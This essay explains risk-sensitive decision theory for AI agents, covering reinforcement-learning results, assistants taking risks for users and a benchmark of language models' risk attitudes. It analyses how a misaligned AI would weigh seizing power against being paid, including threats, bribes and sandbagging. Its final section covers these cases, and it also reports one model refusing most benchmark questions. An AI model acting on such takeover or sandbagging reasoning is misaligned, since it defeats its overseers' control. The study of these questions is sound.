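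Curving the utility function has a different effect. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that crosses a grid toward one of six exits. The agent's reward shrinks by a fifth with each step of delay. The second exit gives 70 or nothing on a coin flip, the third gives 40 or 10, and the fourth gives a sure 20. A risk-neutral agent heads for the second exit. The cautious agents use an "entropic" measure, which ranks gambles the same way as a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion. With α = 0.5 the agent chooses the third exit, and with α = 1.5 it chooses the fourth.

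An agent with r(p) = p² would choose the second exit, like the risk-neutral agent, because its value for the coin flip grows in proportion to the prize. The agent with α = 0.5 values a coin flip between nothing and any prize at no more than 1.39, so it would still refuse if the prize were 70 trillion instead of 70.

### Results from 2025

In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) trained agents to trade an asset whose price tends to return to its long-run average. One of their objectives, the "dual power" measure with a parameter of 2, is REU with r(p) = p². They compared their agents with a standard distributional agent that maximizes its average return.

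| Agent | Average return | REU with r(p) = p² | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, maximizes average | 1.40 | 0.21 | −1.76 |
| New design, maximizes average | 1.43 | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| New design, maximizes REU | 1.01 | 0.46 | −0.62 |
| New design, maximizes worst 20% | 0.56 | 0.29 | −0.21 |

The REU maximizer's REU is more than twice the standard agent's. Most of that gain comes from the new design, since the agent in the second row, which has the new design but no risk function, reaches 0.43. Adding the risk function raised REU by only 0.03, about as much as results varied between training runs, and lowered the average return by 0.42. It did change the agent's behavior, reducing the expected gap between the returns of two independent episodes from about 2.0 to 1.1. REU deducts half of this gap from the average return.

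The same researchers later applied mixtures of the average and CVaR to medicine, investment and robotics, in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025). Their medical test used a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent chooses doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. Learning only from stored records, a standard agent averaged 71.8 overall and 37.3 in its worst tenth of episodes. Adding the risk measure to the same algorithm raised these scores to 76.0 and 43.7.

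For the investment test, agents learned from about 16 years of daily prices for a fund of US shares, a gold fund and cash, and then traded over the following four years. The standard agent's portfolio fell by as much as 24% from its peak. An agent that gave 80% of the weight to the worst fifth of its outcomes limited the fall to 15%, but its average score dropped from 100 to 85.

Caution did not always help. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot that learned from stored data, the risk measure lowered the average score from 68 to 54 and the score in the worst fifth of episodes from 57 to 43. Moghimi and Ku think the cause is noise, because an agent has few examples of its worst returns and so estimates them least accurately, and a risk-averse agent gives these estimates the most weight.

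Research has also moved toward agents whose caution a user can adjust. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) proposes training a navigation agent under many sets of weights, so that training covers a range of attitudes to risk before deployment.

### One plan or a series of choices

The five-step procedure chooses a single action, but an episode may contain hundreds. The simplest approach is to repeat the procedure at every step, as Dabney and colleagues' agent does. Such an agent chooses like the sophisticated agent in the staged lottery. The plan with the highest REU at the start may not have the highest REU later, so the agent can end up with a policy it would not have chosen at first. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods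 don't reliably optimize either the risk measure of the whole episode or a "nested" measure, which applies the risk function to its own results at each step.

The nested measure is consistent over time, but it compounds the agent's caution. Suppose a disaster requires three accidents in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 100. Its overall probability is one in a million, and with r(p) = p² the agent should count it as about two in a million. Under the nested measure, the weight nearly doubles at each stage, so the disaster counts as about eight in a million. A jackpot that requires three lucky steps, each also with a chance of 1 in 100, counts as one in a trillion with or without nesting.

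To carry out the plan that was best at the start, the agent usually has to remember how well it has done so far, because for many objectives the current state of the game is not enough to determine the best action. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a running total of past rewards to the state solves this problem for a range of objectives, including CVaR.

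Moghimi and Ku use the same running total for their broader family of measures. Their method turns REU into a series of expected utility problems. They build a utility function from the agent's current distribution of returns. With r(p) = p², the slope of this function at any return is twice the chance of a higher return. They then train the agent to maximize the expected value of this function, build a new function from the new returns, and repeat.

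In one episode, an agent started out maximizing the average of its worst 50% of outcomes. To stay consistent with that goal, it had to act at later steps as if it were maximizing the average of a different share, which ranged from the worst 8% to the worst 82%. The share changed because the threshold for its total return was fixed for the whole episode. After a good start, only very bad luck could bring the total below that threshold, so the agent concentrated on the few futures in which that would happen.

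The method can still get stuck on an inferior plan. Moghimi and Ku prove that a lower bound on the objective rises from round to round, but they don't prove that the agent reaches the best plan. Suppose the agent starts by taking a sure 1 when it could instead flip a coin for 0 or 1,000. The flip has an REU of 250, but the utility function built from a sure 1 is flat above 1. Winning 1,000 therefore counts no more than getting 1, while getting 0 counts as worse, so the agent keeps refusing the flip. Varied early experience may prevent this, but an agent is unlikely to come across a rare, enormous prize by chance.

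### Payoffs too rare to sample

If a payoff has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per episode, an agent that samples 1,000 episodes has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the agent never sees the payoff, it gives the payoff no weight, however large the payoff is and whether the agent maximizes REU, CVaR or the average.

When the payoff does appear, the agent overestimates its probability. If the jackpot occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the agent estimates its chance at 0.1%, and r(p) = p² gives it a weight of one in a million instead of the correct one in a trillion. Averaged over many samples of 1,000 episodes, the jackpot's weight is about a thousand times too high. The weight of an equally rare disaster is about right on average, but 999 samples out of 1,000 contain no disaster, and in those the agent gives it no weight.

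Even with unlimited data, an agent can miss rare outcomes if it stores too little of what it learns. Some of the agents in *Beyond CVaR* represent the distribution of returns by 200 points, and the lowest marks the return that 0.25% of outcomes fall below. A disaster with a smaller chance than that barely affects these points. The agent in effect ignores both tails, as in Beckstead and Thomas's tail discounting, although nobody chose this threshold for ethical reasons. Dabney and colleagues' agent samples only 32 points from its learned returns each time it acts, so in about 72% of its risk-neutral decisions the sample doesn't include even an outcome with a 1% chance.

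One response is to extrapolate. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) and Davar, Godin and Garrido's *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) rely on a theorem that, for a wide range of distributions, losses beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale parameter and a shape parameter, and the shape determines how slowly the tail thins out. An agent can estimate both parameters from large but not extreme losses, then calculate how bad the extreme ones should be.

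The answer depends heavily on the shape. Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes have losses above 10, and the scale is 2. With a shape of 0, the average loss in the worst 0.01% of episodes is about 24. A shape of 0.3 gives 65, and 0.5 gives 185. Fifty losses are too few to distinguish these shapes reliably.

Extrapolation also assumes that the worst losses continue the pattern of the moderate ones. This is reasonable for a market crash, which resembles a bad week on a larger scale. But the agent has experienced no milder versions of a threat like the mugger's, so it can give the threat weight only if it gets a probability from a source other than its own returns.

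## An AI assistant that takes risks for its user

Developers who train an agent with a risk function must choose which function to use. For an assistant that books travel or invests savings, an obvious candidate is its user's risk function. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) examine this idea in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three linked papers for the research group Rethink Priorities, and mostly reject it.

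Their example is two people, Nate and Kate, each planning a dinner out. They can try a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations or book a mediocre one. Both like the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table there. Suppose the fashionable restaurant is worth 10 to each of them, the mediocre one 4 and no dinner 0. Nate maximizes expected utility, so trying the fashionable restaurant is worth 5 to him and he goes. Kate has the risk function r(p) = p², so trying it is worth 2.5 to her and she books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would choose the same restaurant for both.

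An assistant can also misread the reason for a choice. A third diner, Tate, avoids the fashionable restaurant because of the food and doesn't particularly dislike risk. If Tate values a dinner there at 5, trying for a table is worth 2.5, the same as for Kate. But if the chance of a table rises to 75%, trying is worth 5.6 to Kate, who now wants to go, and 3.75 to Tate, who doesn't. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore prefer to keep utilities and attitudes to risk separate, as REU does.

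They illustrate REU with Samuelson's bet, a coin flip that loses 100 or wins 200. With r(p) = p², the bet is worth −25, so an assistant with this function would decline it. A power above 1 makes an agent cautious, although they reverse this rule at one point in their appendix. The same function gives widely different values to three of their other bets, which each have an expected utility of 4.5.

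| Bet, in units of utility | EU | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: win 10 or lose 1 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| Coin flip: win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001 | 4.5 | about −500,000 |
| One chance in a million of winning 5,499,999, otherwise lose 1 | 4.5 | about −1 |

A risk-neutral assistant would accept all three on its user's behalf. One with Kate's risk function would accept only the first.

### Proxy or tool

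Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways an assistant can relate to its user. A proxy acts in the user's place, as a lawyer or personal secretary does, so it should take the risks the user would take. A tool only has to produce good results, and its developer decides how much risk it takes or offers a short menu of settings, much as American employers offer their staff a few retirement funds. One such menu, from the broker Charles Schwab, has no all-stock portfolio. Its conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, and its aggressive one 10% a year, with a maximum loss of 44%.

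The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why the user's attitude to risk matters. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet and wins. If the client's caution was only a strategy for ending up with money, the bet seems to have done no harm. If the client minds the risk itself, the bet did harm even though it paid off. People who mind the risk itself therefore have reason to want a proxy, while a tool can serve the others well even if its strategy differs from theirs. Buchak regards a risk function as a strategy, so her account supports copying the user's risk function less than one might expect.

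An AI assistant that adopts a reckless user's attitude to risk can do little damage booking dinner, but it can ruin the user when investing their savings. With the risk-inclined function r(p) = √p and utility linear in dollars, a $1 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning is worth buying once the prize exceeds $1,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a responsible developer could offer an assistant that might put all of a user's money into lottery tickets. They recommend guardrails that keep assistants within a reasonable range of risk attitudes, but they don't specify the limits of that range because these depend on the stakes and the kind of decision.

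Cautious users can be dangerous too, if other people bear the risk. Someone who dreads being late might tell a self-driving car to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, because speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time. A car that acted purely as the passenger's proxy would follow those priorities. Its developer can set a limit that also protects pedestrians.

A developer who sets limits on an assistant's risk-taking takes on responsibility, and may be tempted to pass it back by having the user approve each risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think approval counts only if the user has the time and information to make a real decision. They cite a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian and prosecutors charged only the test driver. The car had alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably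 have prevented the crash.

Under Buchak's principle, an assistant should be as cautious as is reasonable when its developer doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that a client can complain about missed gains as well as losses, and that treating losses as more serious already assumes risk aversion. The assistant's default level of caution then depends on how cautious the developer is.

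### Why a user's risk function is hard to learn

An AI assistant that acts for a user has to find out the user's attitude to risk. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), assistants never observe their users' true preferences directly and have to infer them from prompts, past behavior and demographic information.

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a list of choices. In Charles Holt and Susan Laury's 2002 version, a safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both lotteries have a 10% chance of paying their higher amount, and this chance rises by ten percentage points in each later row. A risk-neutral person chooses the safe lottery four times and then switches to the risky one. Someone with r(p) = p² and utility linear in dollars chooses the safe lottery six times, but an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the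 square root of the amount won does too. An assistant therefore can't tell from the list whether its user is cautious like Bob or like Alice, and Bob and Alice would want different things if the lowest payoff were much higher.

Holt and Laury found that people are more cautious when they will receive the money than when the choices are hypothetical. Their subjects also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the payoffs were real. So a user's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

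People's answers about risk also depend on how they are asked. They are more cautious when selling a lottery than when buying one, and they behave differently when they choose between two lotteries than when they put a price on each. Holt and Laury reported in a 2014 review that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method, so an assistant can't correct for the method by adjusting everyone's answers by the same amount.

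Clatterbuck and colleagues would not fit REU, or any other formula, to a user's answers. Experiments show that people don't maximize expected utility, but economists haven't agreed on a theory that describes them better, and one person may fit different theories in different situations. This is a problem for a developer who wants to predict what a particular user would do, though not an objection to Buchak, whose theory is about rational choice.

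A more direct question seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, and the answers predicted their behavior in experiments with real payoffs. A single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation in their attitudes across areas of life such as health, driving and money. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an assistant ask for a score from 0 to 10 and assign the user to one of five classes. It would have users who answer 0 or 1 arrive six hours before an international flight, those in the middle three hours before, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant could later adjust to what it learns about a user's flights, but would not apply this to the user's investments.

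They expect this sort of tool to do better than a proxy that learns entirely from data, though they have not tested it. For most everyday bookings, a rough class is probably enough. But an assistant can't work out from a score of 3 how much weight to give a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy, so the developer would have to decide that.

Giving a model the chosen attitude to risk is a separate task from choosing it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared instructions, examples in the prompt and further training, and found that further training changed a model's attitude most reliably.

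### One user's risks or everyone's

A developer's settings may govern millions of choices, while each user faces only a few of them. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whom an artificial agent is deciding for, and calls this question the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for the individual user, or for the designer or regulator who controls all the agents of its type.

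In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue center can either save one person for certain at one accident or respond to another, where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.75 lives, so a cautious dispatcher chooses the certain rescue. Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a regulator must decide a hundred such cases at once. Always gambling saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Compared with the certain rescue, each gamble loses one life or gains two, which is Samuelson's bet with lives instead of dollars. Even with r(p) = p², the hundred gambles taken together are worth about 141.5 lives, against 100 for the certain rescues.

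In another case, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing one person at the roadside if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in their lane because this rules out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

A risk function explains these drivers' caution poorly. With r(p) = p² and every death equally bad, each of these small chances counts about double, so changing lanes is still better. With r(p) = pᵏ, staying is better only if k is above about 480. More plausibly, the drivers consider a crash that kills two people more than three times as bad as a crash that kills one. In that case their caution comes from their utilities, and repeating the choice gives them no reason to change lanes.

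Thoma accepts that both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If agents copy cautious users, the combined results will almost certainly be worse. If they follow the regulator's view, they will take risks that their users reject, and the users will have to live with the consequences. Designers and users can't easily share responsibility either, because the two points of view require different programs and a designer can implement only one.

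The regulator's view is most convincing when the risks are independent and one person's gain can make up for another's loss, as with lives saved by a rescue service. It is less convincing for an assistant that manages savings, since a client who loses a pension gets nothing from other clients' profits. Flaws that all the agents share would also weaken the case for this view.

### How current models choose

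Thoma points out that engineers usually design artificial agents to maximize the expected value of some objective, which in effect adopts the regulator's view without debate. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent language models also tend toward risk neutrality. Its main tests covered nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

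The researchers measure a model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to a given gamble. In the basic test, the model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They present each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times, then fit a curve to find the amount at which the model would take the sure option half the time.

An agent that values every token equally and has r(p) = p² would have a certainty equivalent of 5. A risk-neutral agent should have one of 10, but the test gives about 9.5 if the agent takes the gamble over 9 sure tokens and the sure option when the two are tied at 10. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Even GPT-4.1 was much less cautious than the agent with r(p) = p², since its result corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4. The smaller models'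 results changed less steadily between versions, but all were within half a token of risk neutrality by GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. Most older models could also do the calculation, but they more often let details of the scenario override it. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

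The newer models are not risk-neutral everywhere, however. In a test with dollars, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the gamble, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 from nothing to about 8%. With utility linear in dollars, an agent with r(p) = p² would give up 25% at any stakes. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion that gave up 5% at $10 would give up 48% at $1,000. The models' caution grows with the stakes, but far more slowly than constant absolute risk aversion implies. A fixed risk function alone can't explain this growth. A user who tried out one of these assistants with a small sum would underestimate its caution with a large one.

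Some models also became more cautious when the researchers asked them to choose for a human by estimating that person's preferences.

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

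Llama 4 Maverick was also more cautious when choosing for a human. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, like GPT-5.6, made no meaningful distinction. Most people are risk-averse, so these four models would often be poor proxies unless someone told them more about the user.

### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. When it had to invest a teachers' pension fund, for example, it acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average return but argued that the fund's first duty was to meet its obligations.

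In another scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14. An agent with r(p) = p² that valued every independent decision equally would take the gamble, which it would value at 27.5 decisions. Opus 5 explained that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that explanation is accurate, its choice reflects its values more than its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

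Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four models in a separate test that included Grok 4.6. The standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens, compared with no more than 0.034 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others, but their figures show the opposite. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately.

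Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about gambling with its own tokens and 69% of those about gambling for a human. Refusing a question is different from choosing the sure amount, although Mikaelson and colleagues call the refusals extreme risk aversion. The refusals also depended on the wording. In the scenario about independent decisions, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. A safety filter returned the refusals without giving a reason, so they are weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would weigh a risk.

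Other studies offer mixed evidence on how well such results carry over to new tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models on navigation, emergency triage and investment, and finds consistent risk attitudes in some models. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

### What even odds leave out

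All the gambles in the November benchmark had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that safety may depend more on very small chances of extreme outcomes. If utility is linear in tokens, an even-odds test measures the risk function at only one point, r(0.5).

Suppose a model has a certainty equivalent of 5 tokens, so that r(0.5) = 0.25. The function r(p) = p² fits this result, but so does a convex function made of two straight lines, r(p) = p/2 for probabilities up to 0.5 and r(p) = 1.5p − 0.5 above that. With r(p) = p², the model would give up a sure 1 unit for a one-in-a-million chance at a prize only if the prize exceeded a trillion units, whereas with the two-line function it would do so for any prize above 2 million units.

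Risk neutrality at even odds doesn't show how a language model treats small chances. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a four-parameter choice model to several language models and found that most conversational ones overweight some probabilities, while reasoning models follow the fitted formula almost perfectly. A language model that values a coin flip for 20 tokens at 10 tokens could still overweight the mugger's one-in-a-million promise or ignore it.

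## Paying an AI not to seize power

Developers may also want an AI agent to be cautious in case it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they never intended. Suppose an AI ends up caring only about making paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control. In their June 2026 report for the research group Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed giving AIs something to lose. Developers would pay them for their work, let them spend the money more or less as they liked, and stop paying any that rebelled.

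An AI that values every unit of resources equally and has an even chance of taking over the universe would have to be paid at least half the universe not to try. It might not believe such an offer, and if it were paid, it would be well placed to seize the rest. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs so that each extra unit of money, computing power or any other resource is worth less to them than the one before.

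### The $394 offer

The recommended target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which an AI maximizes the expected value of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α measures how sharply the utility function bends. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $400 has a utility of 0.98, and no amount of money has a utility above 1.

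Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over everything if it rebels, and will end up with nothing if it fails. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.5 to it. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, so the AI would cooperate if promised that amount.

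If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 today is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an AI that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, this wage is about a thousandth of what leading companies charge for a day's output. Forethought suggests paying tens to thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them, and because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

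In general, if q is the chance of being paid and s is the chance of a successful takeover, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(q/(q − s)). If the AI thinks a successful takeover is more likely than being paid, no sum is large enough.

### The same choice with a risk function

Suppose the AI's utility is linear in resources and its risk function is r(p) = p². A 50% chance of everything then gets a weight of 0.25, and a 51% chance of payment gets 0.2601. To make the AI cooperate, developers would have to offer it about 96% of everything (0.25/0.2601). An expected utility maximizer with linear utility would require 98%.

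| Chance of takeover | Chance of payment | EU, linear utility | REU with r(p) = p², linear utility | CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 98% of everything | 96% of everything | about $394 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 31% | $81 |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 1.2% | $12 |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | $1.02 |

The risk function helps very little in the first row because it gives similar weights to two similar probabilities, so the size of the takeover prize determines the choice, as the size of the mugger's promises did. It helps more when takeover is much less likely than payment, but even in the last row the price is a ten-thousandth of everything.

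A more extreme risk function could lower the price. In the first row, with r(p) = pᵏ, bringing the payment down to a millionth of everything takes an exponent of about 700. An AI with that risk function would be useless for most purposes, since it would rather have $1 for certain than a 99% chance of $1,100. It would also choose to steal in an example from Forethought, which warns that an overly cautious AI may prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. With linear utility, any exponent above about 5.5 produces this preference, as does CARA utility with α above about 0.07.

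The offer is cheap because utility has a ceiling. Adding r(p) = p² to the CARA utility function lowers the payment from about $394 to $325, which is small compared with the saving from the ceiling.

A ceiling can do this without making the AI cautious with small sums. If α is one in a million instead of 0.01, the AI is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility would value that coin flip at only $500. The CARA agent with the smaller α would still choose a 51% chance of about $3.94 million over a 50% chance of everything. That payment is 10,000 times the earlier one, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks the work of a very capable AI could easily cover it.

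### Which reasons count against a risk function

Forethought gives four reasons to prefer CARA to other kinds of caution, including Buchak's. CARA puts a ceiling on utility, makes the agent's choices independent of its background wealth, is easy to reward accurately, and is stable when the agent reflects on its preferences. Some of these reasons are objections to linear utility, and others apply to any theory with a risk function. The table separates them by showing how each applies to an REU maximizer with r(p) = p² and either linear or CARA utility.

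| Property | EU with CARA utility | REU with linear utility | REU with CARA utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility has a ceiling | Yes | No | Yes |
| A known change in wealth never alters a choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unrelated gamble never alters a choice | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary reward training can aim at it | Yes | No | No |
| Immune to the usual money pumps | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing a bet once means refusing any series of it | Yes | No | No |

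Buchak's theory allows any utility function, so the ceiling on utility is not an objection to it. The agent's wealth is not an objection either, provided the agent knows how much it has. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome changes CARA utilities only by a constant and a positive multiple, so every REU comparison stays the same and a rich AI would be as reluctant to rebel as a poor one.

Uncertainty about its other wealth can change which option an AI chooses, even if it has CARA utility. Suppose an AI with CARA utility (α = 0.01) and r(p) = p² can take $20 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. It values the flip at about $17, so it takes the $20. If it is also waiting to hear whether it has won $1,000 on a separate coin flip, it values the first flip at about $31 and takes that instead. Without the risk function, it would value the first flip at about $38 in both situations.

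This matters for training because a developer has to know which choice is right in order to reward it. With plain CARA, the right choice doesn't depend on what other payments the AI hopes for or whether it counts other instances' earnings as its own, but adding a risk function makes it depend on both.

CARA also fits ordinary reinforcement learning. Forethought derives a rule for converting rewards into payments that makes any such training teach caution. For example, an AI might receive $11 for a reward of 1, $69 for a reward of 5 and $230 for a reward of 9. An AI that maximizes average reward is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 1 or 9. It is therefore indifferent between a sure $69 and an even chance of $11 or $230, as CARA with α = 0.01 requires. The rule can't teach caution on tasks with only two possible returns, though developers could get around this by letting the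 AI bet on its own success. No such rule exists for REU, because REU isn't the average of any fixed score for outcomes.

The argument from stability also counts against REU. An expected utility maximizer with CARA utility satisfies the axioms that protect against money pumps, while an REU maximizer lacks that protection whatever its utility function. Satisfying the axioms shows that nobody can exploit the AI's preferences with money pumps, but not that a capable AI would keep endorsing a preference for $394 over the universe. Forethought concedes that this preference looks unwise to humans.

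With CARA utility and α = 0.01, an agent rejects a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, alone or in a package of any size, with or without r(p) = p². Under CARA alone, it accepts a flip that wins $20 or loses $10. With r(p) = p² added, it refuses one such flip but accepts a package of 20. Repetition therefore pushes this agent toward plain CARA, never toward risk neutrality. Thoma's long-run argument could gradually cancel the effect of its risk function, but would leave in place the utility ceiling that keeps takeover unattractive.

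### A utility function with no floor

CARA utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, and it drops exponentially as wealth falls below zero. Forethought illustrates this with an AI whose utility rises with the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, again with α = 0.01. This AI will give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

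The 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million. Even at a probability of one in 100 million, they lower expected utility by almost 5, and blue paperclips can never add more than 1. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility would give this outcome about twice the weight of its probability, but would still accept the risk for a near-certain gain of one blue paperclip.

With linear utility, a threat that becomes ten times less likely has to become ten times larger to count as much in the decision, whereas under CARA with α = 0.01 it has to grow by only about 230 paperclips. This AI is immune to the mugger's promises but far more vulnerable to threats than any risk-avoidant agent with linear utility.

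For an AI that cares only about its own wealth and can't go into debt, the worst possible outcome is having $0. The danger comes from AIs that also care about something that can go very badly, because they might want to take over to prevent a catastrophe.

Forethought answers that payment reduces this temptation. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a catastrophe involving 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling succeeds half the time, so it leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves the chance at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips, which makes the catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad by the AI's values. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to a little under a 10% chance of the full catastrophe, so the AI cooperates.

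The margin is tiny at $394, though a larger payment would widen it. The more serious weakness is the assumption that a dollar still buys a paperclip's worth of improvement during a catastrophe. If the catastrophe destroyed the AI or made its money worthless, the AI would be comparing 20% with 10%, and it would rebel.

Unpredictable events give the AI another reason to want control, because people's actions could affect paperclip production for centuries. The effect on the required payment is very small. In an example where takeover would yield 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of such uncertainty raises that payment from the equivalent of 392.95 paperclips to 393.18.

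An AI that cares directly about human welfare would be more dangerous. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to end humanity to prevent that future. Pettigrew's risk-avoidant donor favored extinction because of her risk function, but this AI could favor it because of its utility function alone. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare, and to aim for AIs that follow instructions within rules.

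### Manipulation, usefulness and delay

If small payments can steer an AI, a rival company or another misaligned AI might also try to steer it by promising far more than the developers do. But a larger promise hardly matters to the AI if the developers' payment would already bring its utility close to the maximum. For example, if it thinks the developers have a 51% chance of paying it $394 and an outsider has no more than a 50% chance of paying anything, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the universe. The AI may also find the developers' offer more credible, because they can build up a record of paying and any outside offer might be one of their tests.

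This reply deals with bribes better than with threats, because there is no limit to how bad a harm can be. Suppose an outsider threatens the AI with something terrible, and the AI would lose its wages by giving in. If the harm is large enough, the AI mainly considers the chance of suffering it with no payment to offset it. An AI that is 90% sure its wages would arrive and do some good even if the harm occurred will resist unless giving in makes the harm at least ten times less likely. If it is only 51% sure, halving the chance of harm is nearly enough to make it give in. Developers could offer extra pay for reporting threats, but the AI would still need to trust them a great deal.

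Such a timid AI could still be useful, because the proposal makes it cautious only about its own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. The AI also need not work less hard as it gets richer, since its utility function describes how it chooses between gambles, not how much effort it will make for another dollar.

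Payment might also make a misaligned AI more useful by giving it less reason to underperform deliberately. Suppose doing a piece of safety research honestly would lower the AI's chance of takeover from 50% to 49%. An AI with linear utility would require almost 2% of the universe to do it, or about 1.3% if its risk function is r(p) = p². With CARA utility and α = 0.01, Forethought puts the price at $1.99.

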